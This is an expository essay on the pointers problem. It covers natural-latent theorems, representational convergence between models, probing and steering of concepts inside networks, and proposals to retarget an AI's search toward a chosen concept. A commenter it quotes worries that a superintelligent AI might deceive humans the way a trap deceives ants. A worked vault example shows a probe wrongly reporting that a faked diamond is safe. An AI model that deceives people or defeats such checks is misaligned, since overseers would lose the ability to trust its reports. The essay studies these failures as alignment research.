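A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose two people buy the same morning's newspaper and each spills coffee on their copy. Either copy is enough to identify the edition, so the edition is redundant. Someone who knows the edition learns nothing about one copy from the stains on the other, so the edition also mediates.

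Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas that has settled in a closed container. X₁ is the exact state of all the molecules in one small region, and X₂ is the same for a region some distance away. Each region contains so many molecules that the temperature can be estimated very precisely from it alone, and the estimates are nearly the same. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the remaining details of one region are almost no help in predicting the state of the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

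### The theorems

The central theorem is that if Λ and Λ′ are latents over the same observables, Λ satisfies mediation, and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Mediation implies that Λ contains all the information X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Λ′ because redundancy implies that both contain it.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the theorem in the language of information theory, where the argument takes one line:

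H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′ ; Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁ ; X₂ | Λ) = 0

Once Λ is known, H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ′, and I is the information two variables still share. The first step holds because a variable shares all its information with itself. The second holds because one copy of Λ′ can be computed from X₁ and the other from X₂, so the copies can't share more information than X₁ and X₂ do. That amount is zero because Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂.

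Let Λ′ be Alice's latent and Λ be Bob's. If hers is natural, it satisfies redundancy. If his explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, it satisfies mediation. So his latent determines hers, even if he has never thought about hers. For example, Bob may have no variable for temperature and instead track every molecule in the left-hand region. Someone who understood his records could calculate the temperature from the molecules' average energy.

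The second theorem proves the converse. Suppose that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, and that she wants a guarantee that it can be calculated from any latent satisfying mediation that Bob might use. Bob might use X₁ itself, which satisfies mediation because X₁ cannot vary once he knows it. Her latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. He might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so only a natural latent gives her the guarantee. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent can therefore be calculated from the other.

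This partly answers the puzzle of the dice-watchers. Either half of a thousand rolls gives a good estimate of the die's bias, and the halves are independent once the bias is known, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two halves. The second watcher has no variable for the bias, but if he remembers the first 500 rolls, the bias can be estimated from his memory.

### A coin with numbers

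Real cases almost never satisfy the conditions exactly. An exact natural latent requires some quantity that both observables fix with certainty, with everything else about them independent. The theorems therefore allow for errors. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, both in bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin and thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

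The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent for anyone who knows it. The median is only approximately redundant. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time will almost always give a majority of heads in both batches, but a nearly fair coin may not. Since 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, Carol is in real doubt about the median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. She gives this a probability of about 0.06, and her uncertainty in that case is about 1 bit, so her average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits (the exact calculation gives 0.058). The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit for someone who doesn't.

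The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. A majority of heads is consistent with a bias of 0.6 or 0.9, so the median doesn't determine the bias. The median also doesn't account for everything the two batches have in common, so it isn't a natural latent.

### How much the assumptions demand

The theorems require Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. That is a strong requirement for a person and an AI built to predict better than people do. Approximate agreement isn't always enough, as *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* shows with a communication line that carries a million bits. In its example, Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence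 would convert either to the other's view. That is tiny next to a million bits, so their predictions are close by the usual measure, but Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty.

Readers of the post defended the theory, arguing that Alice and Bob really believe very different things about the line, and that agents with somewhat different experience are unlikely to differ in this way. A sensible agent might also keep both hypotheses, each with its own latent, instead of blending them. Other natural latents for the same line come closer, since Alice and Bob would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages, but nobody knew whether this works in general.

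According to a commenter under the online version of *Natural Latents*, a robust theorem would guarantee an approximate mapping from a superintelligent AI's latents for some part of the world to people's latents, provided the AI was not much better than people at predicting that part. The reply agreed, but repeated that the theorems don't always tolerate approximate agreement, although a version based on algorithmic information does. The network that detects failing pumps by sound predicts far better than the mechanic, so even a robust theorem might not connect its features to his concepts.

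Alice and Bob must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. *Condensation and relevance* describes the assumption as agreement on a few objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, from which a shared stock of abstract concepts should follow. This is plausible for thermometers, but much less so for the states of mind that make the pointers problem hard. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be content. If X₁ is his expression at breakfast and X₂ his tone of voice at dinner, she and an AI might predict both about equally well, but neither shows whether he is content, since he may be pretending. Activity in two regions of his brain might each show it, but she has no predictions about his brain for the AI to agree with. A commenter on the paper raised much the same concern, that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't come close to determining. Combining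 many observations could help if his mood varies from day to day, just as 500 rolls reveal a bias that one roll doesn't, but it wouldn't help if he pretends every day.

A further gap concerns latents that contain random noise. The strict redundancy condition rules these out by making the latent a function of each observable. A looser condition allows them, and requires only that someone who knows one observable learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, a strict one exists with an error at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof that nobody could repair. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026) gives a new proof, written with the help of language models and verified by a proof-checking program. It bounds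 the sum of the errors, with a constant of 1,771 rather than nine.

A loose latent with a total error of 0.001 bits therefore guarantees a strict one with an error of at most 1.8 bits, which is more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, can carry. Commenters soon lowered the constant to 96, which would reduce the error to about 0.1 bits. Lorell's tests suggest a true value of around 2, and a commenter reported that it can't be below 1.948.

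Even when all their assumptions hold, the theorems establish only that a translation exists. Bob might store his records of the left-hand region in a code that nobody can break in practice. His latent would still determine the temperature, but nobody could calculate the temperature from it. In the vault example, the theorems can guarantee that a direct translator exists, but not that it is simple or that training would find it. Wentworth and Lorell also note that two agents who want to talk still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

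They don't present the theory as a tool for today's systems either. When asked about applications, they replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

### From gases to friendship

Most of the worked examples are physical. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, notes that Wentworth and Lorell often discuss gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, but very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate about alignment concerns concepts of that kind. The post proposes a list of cases the theory should handle, starting with balls, oranges and a container of gas, moving on to dogs in general and one particular dog, Fido, and ending with monogamy and consciousness.

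The theory could handle a category such as dogs by taking X₁ and X₂ to be two groups of unrelated dogs. Someone who knew the general facts about dogs would learn little about one group from the other, and most of those facts could be learned from either group alone. A single dog would reveal fewer of them, because a chihuahua, for example, is a poor guide to the size of dogs.

A particular friendship might work in a similar way. Let X₁ be how two friends treat each other this year and X₂ how they treat each other next year. If the friendship is stable, either year might reveal it, and the friendship might explain most of what the two years have in common. The general concept of friendship is harder, because the line between friends and good colleagues is unclear. Two people could predict everything about a pair of colleagues and still disagree about whether the colleagues are friends.

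Commenters on the post discussed why some deception isn't called dishonest. A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, which carry home poison as if it were food, but few people would call the trap dishonest. One commenter suspected that this is because people don't think of ants as beings they communicate with, and worried that a superintelligent AI might see humans the same way. Others compared an ambush in wartime with luring enemies into a trap under a white flag. The second seems much worse, perhaps because both sides benefit from being able to surrender. Another commenter suggested that "dishonest" partly means "bad", so people hesitate to apply it to an ambush they approve of. If that is right, two observers who agree on every fact about the ambush, including everything observable, can still disagree about whether to call it dishonest.

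There was some doubt about whether an AI would share even our concept of a chair. Stools, airplane seats and rocking chairs have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An AI has no need to sit, but it would need some such concept to predict what people do in a furniture shop.

Sam Eisenstat's newer theory, condensation, handles more structure by considering models with many latents, each linked to the observations it influences. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* illustrates this with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a separate variable for the center of each cluster and each group. The theory scores models by how little unnecessary information each set of observations requires. If two models both have perfect scores, each concept in one, taken together with the concepts above it, can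 be calculated from its counterpart in the other. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

This seems closer to how people organize the world, since Fido is a dog and dogs are animals. However, a perfect score requires each observation on its own to determine every variable above it. A point in a tight cluster nearly does this, but one kind act doesn't reveal a friendship, so condensation doesn't solve the problem of evidence that is ambiguous case by case.

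### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that his main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had claimed in *AGI Ruin* that an AI doesn't think in human concepts and is alien on a staggering scale.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected concepts used only to predict the natural world to match human ones to a noticeable degree. He expected a worse match for concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own workings. His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand", which depends on effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven different methods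 works on them. He considered human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

This would explain why gases and dogs make better examples than goodness. Temperature is the same whoever measures it. Contentment, pain and control over one's own future involve facts about what human minds are like from the inside, and the AI doesn't have a human mind.

But the AI also has to predict people, whose minds are part of its environment. To predict a student's exam answers, it needs some grasp of what she finds easy, even if nothing is easy for the AI in the same sense. Likewise, an AI can more easily predict someone trying to explain what she values if it has worked out what she is trying to express. One participant in the exchange compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is simpler if you know the right answer. So human values may well appear in the AI's model as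 facts about humans, separate from whatever the AI itself values.

I find this reply convincing for ordinary situations that resemble the ones the AI learned from. It is weaker for questions people have never had to answer, such as which treatment counts as curing depression when the symptoms don't all improve together. An AI can predict everything people do without settling such a question, because their behavior doesn't determine the answer. Even a good match between the AI's concepts and ours would not resolve Yudkowsky's separate doubt about whether machine learning can aim an AI at a chosen target.

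### Whether trained networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as AI models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The main evidence was that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures, though the two kinds of model were trained separately.

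A common test compares nearest neighbors. Researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, they list the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption using the language model, then measure how much the two lists overlap. If the lists always match, the score is 1. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, since each list would contain 10 random picks out of 1,023.

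Studies that compare two models usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, so deep models have more chances of a lucky match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture 500 times and comparing the real score with the scores from the shuffled data, for 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model.

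Making models larger appears to be a slow way to make their representations converge. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, reached an alignment score of 0.154 with vision models. A text model 660 times smaller reached 0.184. It was trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, and it learned to represent related pieces of data similarly rather than to predict the next word. Both scores are low if 1 means perfect agreement, as is usual for such measures.

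The same paper proves a theorem that resembles Wentworth and Lorell's. If pictures and texts show the same world, and the related pairs used in training link the same states of that world, then separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation. This condition also concerns what the learners have in common. Ordinary pictures and texts are unlikely to satisfy it, because captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

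*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested how far the resemblance extends and found that the nearest-neighbor score falls as the number of pictures grows. That makes sense, because in a small set a beagle's nearest neighbors are other dogs, while in a huge set they are other beagles in the same pose, and a caption may not mention the pose. Longer captions raised the score, but it leveled off below the score that two models of the same kind achieve with each other. Among recent language models, better performance on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with better alignment with vision models.

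*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found instead that the trend continues for newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. But like *Back into Plato's Cave*, it found that vision and language models remain much less aligned with each other than models of the same kind are.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. They also found that models combining vision and language fail less often when the two representations are better aligned.

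*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) found that statistical scores reliably distinguish matching pictures and captions from unrelated ones, but are similarly high for near misses that differ only in a fine detail. Losing such details matters for alignment because a diamond and a good fake also differ only in fine details.

### Comparing models with people

The pointers problem concerns people's concepts, so convergence between two models is only indirect evidence about it. Two models may agree because both learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that systems converge because of similarities between the systems themselves. On this view, an AI with different senses, goals or limits might converge on different concepts. One commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* cited studies in which humans sort objects mainly by shape,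 while dogs rely more on size and texture. Humans and dogs live in the same houses, so a shared environment evidently doesn't guarantee shared categories.

More direct comparisons give some support to the optimists. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) lets a picture match several captions and a caption several pictures, and finds that vision and language models share subtle distinctions in meaning that agree with human judgments. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the Platonic hypothesis to brains by treating brain activity as a third view of the same reality, alongside pictures and text. If the hypothesis is right, larger and more capable models should resemble brain activity more closely.

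But judgments about pictures and captions mostly concern what people can see. A model could match people on all of them and still have no variable for whether a man is content or pretending. To test whether it has one, researchers would need cases where they know the answer and the model's usual evidence is misleading. The experiment with quirky models came close, but it used questions such as sums, which the researchers could check themselves.

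## Probing and steering concepts inside trained networks

Two models can represent pictures and captions in similar ways without anyone knowing where either stores a particular concept. To find out, researchers examine the activations, h, that a model computes at each layer for every word or word fragment. Most methods treat h as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions and assume each concept has its own direction there, so the further h extends in the direction for "bridge", the more strongly that concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

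### Three ways to find a concept

A linear probe learns a direction from labeled examples. A researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that don't, records the activations, and looks for a list of weights w that makes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·w))

match the labels as closely as possible. The term h·w multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and p is the probe's probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w to reduce the average of −log p over the texts with the concept and −log(1 − p) over those without it. The network itself doesn't change.

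The simplest steering vector needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for each group of texts and subtracts:

v = mean of h (concept present) − mean of h (concept absent)

To steer a network toward a concept, a researcher replaces its activations h with h + αv while it processes a new text. The vector v is the average of h in texts about the concept minus its average in other texts, and α sets the strength. Suppose h had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in texts about bridges and (1, 1) in other texts. Then v is (2, 0). If a text about cooking produces (1, 1), adding v gives (3, 1), the average for texts about bridges. A negative α suppresses the concept.

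Both methods start from a concept that somebody has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from unlabeled activations. It is a small network with an encoder that turns h into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and a decoder that rebuilds h from them. Training penalizes rebuilding errors and the use of many features at once, so most features are zero for any given word. The reasoning is that a network can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions if only a few are relevant at a time. A person or another language model then labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The decoder also gives each feature a direction, which researchers can use for steering.

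### What finding a concept could mean

Suppose a designer probes the boiler controller and announces that it has the concept of a warm room. She could be making any of four claims:

- The concept is decodable: someone can calculate from the activations whether the room is warm.
- The controller uses it: its later calculations depend on that part of the activations.
- It has the same boundaries as the human concept: it applies wherever people would call the room warm, and not when there is a flame under the thermometer.
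- It would serve as a goal: a controller that pursued it would keep people warm.

An experiment can support one of these claims and say nothing about the others.

### Reading a concept from activations

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared the main methods on 500 concepts, using two fairly small Gemma models. The methods learned each concept from 144 texts, half of which expressed it, and then had to recognize it in about 72 new ones. To make this harder, some of the new texts used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

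| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature with its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

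The detection scores show that very simple tools can decode many concepts. The scores are less impressive given that the word-counting method reached 0.914 without looking inside a network. Wu and colleagues explain that this method exploits statistical regularities in the test texts, which a language model wrote. So a probe that scores well may show only that the texts used characteristic words and the activations preserved them.

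Autoencoders did badly even though the 500 concepts came from their own list of labeled features. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that the advantages earlier work had reported for probes built on autoencoder features disappeared against stronger baselines. The features also worked poorly on data unlike their training data and failed to represent complex concepts. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported negative results and gave autoencoders a lower priority, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

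It isn't clear that autoencoders find the network's own concepts either. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random initialization. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Two different divisions can both be useful, but a designer who wants an AI to protect a diamond needs to know which variable the AI itself treats as the diamond.

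### Changing what a model does

Steering gives a different kind of evidence because it changes the model's output. The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The researchers also found features that responded to pictures of a thing as well as to its name. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the bridge feature turned far up, which brought the bridge into conversations about other subjects.

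Steering a feature shows that later layers respond when someone changes it, but not that the model relies on it otherwise. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to care about the difference. In its experiments, autoencoders with some parts frozen at their random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones at picking out concepts and editing facts inside a model. Apparently, with enough random directions to choose from, some will work for these tasks.

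The table above also shows that the linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. Prompting the model in plain words steered it better than any change to its activations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since brought autoencoders close to the performance of LoRA, a light form of retraining, on the same benchmark. They did it by choosing and labeling the features with supervision, so their method loses some of the independence from human labels that made autoencoders attractive.

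How well steering works depends on the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that some behaviors don't correspond to a single direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and measured how well each concept's representation lined up with the model's output. This measure predicted the effect of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not lined up with the output, and steering them had no effect.

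Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the method to character, finding directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up (hallucination). Given a description of a trait in ordinary language, the method can automatically extract a direction by comparing a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The tests used open models, including Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B according to The Decoder. Researchers could use the vectors to track changes in a model's personality during use, and to predict and control changes caused by further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that steering with a negative α could suppress a trait that retraining had introduced. Traits like sycophancy matter more for alignment than bridges do, and a reader can usually recognize them in a model's answers.

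The strongest evidence that models use concepts comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They found a direction for every word in a model's vocabulary without labeled examples. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

which measures how a small change in the activations at that layer changes the activations at the last layer, for the same position in the text and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 texts. Combining J with the model's own rule for turning its last activations into words gives, for example, a direction for "spider". A small push in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

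Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The "spider" direction is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer became 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the step with a random alternative of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so it wasn't just inserting the new answer.

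The same replacement also worked for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such exchanges succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Exchanges of number words succeeded least often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form. *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

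Gurnee and colleagues also separated what a probe detects from what the model uses in its reasoning. They made ordinary concept vectors for the unspoken steps and split each into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer to match on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when they also held the relevant word directions fixed.

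In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages. The word "Spanish" was readable in the activations about equally often in every task, but only some tasks depended on it.

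If a boiler controller worked this way, a designer could find its "warm" direction, change it, and see the controller's reports about the room change accordingly. But the controller might use a different representation, one she hadn't found, to run the boiler.

### Whether the boundaries match

Labels usually come from the examples that activate a feature most strongly, which are the least likely to show what else activates it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is usually active on inputs unrelated to the bridge. Amplifying the feature can still make the model talk about the bridge. An AI that tried to keep the feature active might do so with many things that aren't bridges.

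Some results suggest that models learn concepts broader than the examples used to find them. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) made vectors for six colors from artificial images that contained only one shade of each. Adding the vectors to the activations of three models processing natural photographs made the models report the new color at least 84.7% of the time. The vectors evidently captured more than one shade, but the test didn't measure where the boundary between colors such as red and orange lies.

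Evidence is mixed on how closely language models' concepts match people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that learning to predict text is enough to produce concepts organized much like human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) grouped items by how more than 40 language models represent them, and found that the groups matched human categories better than chance for every model. But the models' representations correlated only weakly with people's judgments of which members are typical, below 0.2 for most models. A model might therefore group robins and penguins together as birds without treating the robin as the better example. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and some small models matched human categories as well as models a hundred times their size.

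Concepts of emotion are closer to the ones alignment needs. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared people's and models' concepts of emotion using their answers rather than the models' activations. Models treated each emotion as more uniform than people did and kept different emotions further apart. Models from different companies also agreed with each other more than groups of people did, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

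How a researcher chooses a vector can also affect its boundaries. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B with two kinds of vector, taken from questions in English, French and multiple-choice form. "Function vectors" had stronger effects, but the effects of "concept vectors" held up better when the form of the question changed. A researcher who picks the vector with the strongest effect may therefore capture the form of the question along with the concept.

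None of these results shows that a concept would serve as a goal. Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge but did not plan to protect it. Gurnee and colleagues came a little closer when they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the directions for the new content, which included words such as "honest" and "integrity". So concepts can affect how a model behaves as well as what it talks about. But a goal also has to keep its meaning while an agent searches for unusual ways to satisfy it, and these experiments did not test that.

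### A mapping for almost any algorithm

A network doesn't have to store every concept as a direction, and it might store some in a nonlinear form that only a more flexible decoder could read. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers allow such decoders.

They studied a test called causal abstraction, which is stricter than probing. A network passes if interfering with part of it has the same effect as interfering with the corresponding variable in a simpler algorithm. One of their examples is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this needs one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The test works like this:

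1. A mapping picks out the part of the network's activations that is supposed to hold the variable.
2. The researcher runs the network on another sentence, in which the first person named does the giving, and copies that part of the activations into the run on the mango sentence.
3. If the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would, the trial counts as a match.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect mapping exists between any network and any algorithm if the mapping can be any reversible function. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer must preserve all the information in the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The order of the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers. The network must also solve the task, meaning that in ordinary use it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

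An invented example shows why flexibility makes this easy. Suppose a network adds two digits, and each of the 100 possible inputs produces different activations. A table with 100 rows could then list, for each set of activations, whether the first digit is prime. The table would always be right, even if the network never used that information, because the activations identify the input and the table supplies the answer. A mapping flexible enough to pass the causal test has similar freedom, because it can also choose which activations to write back.

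Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The smaller models never learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. A flexible mapping aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and it reached 100% agreement even on untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to perfect agreement only on the fully trained model.

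One objection is that a mapping like this has just memorized its data, and Sutter and colleagues partly agree. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and a mapping they trained on one set of names failed on others. So it makes sense to require that a mapping work on new cases. But their flexible mappings did work on new examples built from the names they were trained on, even when the network itself was untrained, so the requirement must also specify how new the cases should be.

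This matters for the pointers problem because the problem, as Wentworth defines it, is to find which functions of an AI's variables correspond to a human concept, and to say what "correspond" means. Correspondence has to require more than the existence of some function that translates the AI's variables into the human ones. Otherwise, a random network already contains the algorithm for the mango sentence, and a predictor that preserves its input contains every concept that the input determines. Kosoy's agent had a related difficulty when its coarse model was too loose. The theorems on natural latents don't help here, because they put no limit on how complicated a translation may be.

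A researcher therefore has to restrict the functions. If she allows only linear ones, the result is no longer trivial, but she will miss any concept that the network stores in another form. If she allows more complex ones, she has to decide how complex a mapping can be before it is computing the concept itself rather than finding it in the network. Researchers who used probes argued about this for years. They proposed checking how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that the question was never settled. Sutter and colleagues leaned toward the linear hypothesis because the success of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the network's own ability, but they couldn't justify this preference formally and recommended deciding case by case.

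### What human labels can't settle

The most natural way to test a mapping is to try it on new cases, but a researcher can do this only where she knows the right answer. Wu and colleagues point out that probes and steering vectors require the concept to be known in advance. Both methods also require someone to sort the examples.

Suppose the vault's predictor represents whether the diamond is there and whether it looks as if it is there in two perpendicular directions. The diamond's presence adds 1 unit in the first direction, and its appearance adds 2 units in the second. In every scene that people can label, either both are true or neither is, so the difference in means is the sum of these two vectors. The dot product of the activations with this sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 when the diamond is there and 0 when it is gone, and a cutoff of 2.5 sorts every labeled scene correctly. If a thief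 then swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, only the appearance is active. The score is 4, which is above the cutoff, so the vault's owner wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe.

If the strengths were reversed, the fake would score 1 and the owner would get the right answer. The labels are the same in both cases, and more scenes of the same kind would change nothing. The probes on quirky models mostly kept tracking the truth in harder cases, but the researchers could check those cases.

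Autoencoders avoid part of this limit, since they can learn from scenes that nobody can judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Undetected fakes would show the diamond's appearance without the diamond, so an autoencoder that saw enough of them might learn a separate feature for each. The owner would then have two features that match on every scene she understands. To tell which was which, she would have to know what happened in the scenes where they differ. She could stage some fakes herself, but only with tricks she can think of.

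The word directions of Gurnee and colleagues don't need sorted examples either. But the direction for "diamond" is whatever makes the model more likely to output "diamond", and people also use that word for convincing fakes. The basic method is also limited to concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, which excludes "content, and not just pretending".

Labels can also fail to settle whether a concept applies even when no facts are hidden. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (September 2026) found that image networks form coherent representations of familiar concepts but not of unfamiliar or shifted ones. For language models, its hardest case is hate speech, because even trained annotators systematically disagree about what counts. A probe trained on the majority's labels would learn where the majority draws the line. Similarly, a probe trained on psychiatrists'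 diagnoses could learn how they use the word "depression" now. It would also score a patient whose drug only suppresses her symptoms, but those diagnoses couldn't establish whether the score was right.

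## Optimizing hard for a concept that has been found

Suppose a designer finds the direction for "warm" in her boiler controller, and it fits every case she can check, despite the difficulties with labels. She might then give the controller the goal of warmth as it represents it. Two proposals would do the same with a much more capable AI.

### Aiming an AI at one of its own concepts

Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" proposal, from *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), assumes that the AI has learned a concept of whatever its designers want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intent. It also assumes that the AI has a general-purpose search process, one way of planning that works for any goal. People seem to have something like this. Wentworth's example is a colleague who had to house 13 people, ship books abroad and set a website's moderation policies.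 If both assumptions hold, designers could find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's target.

Wentworth considers this a true reduction because designers would set the AI's goal themselves and would no longer have to hope that training produces the one they intended. They would still have to choose the goal, which he expected to be more like writing it in the AI's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to write than "human values". He also warned that the plan isn't robust enough for a superintelligent AI, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

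Commenters mostly questioned the search process. One argued that an AI with limited computing power might compare only ten plans, or a million, so most of its skill would lie in which plans it thought of, and that skill might be tied to its old goal. For example, the chess program Stockfish relies on shortcuts for judging whether a position is winning, which would be of little use if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts suit an environment rather than a goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is an equally helpful guide whatever the destination. *Searching for Goals*, a project inspired by Wentworth's post, looked for a search process in a small trained agent. It found reflexes that researchers could partly redirect to new goals but no long-range planning that they could redirect, though results from such a simple agent are weak evidence about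 larger ones.

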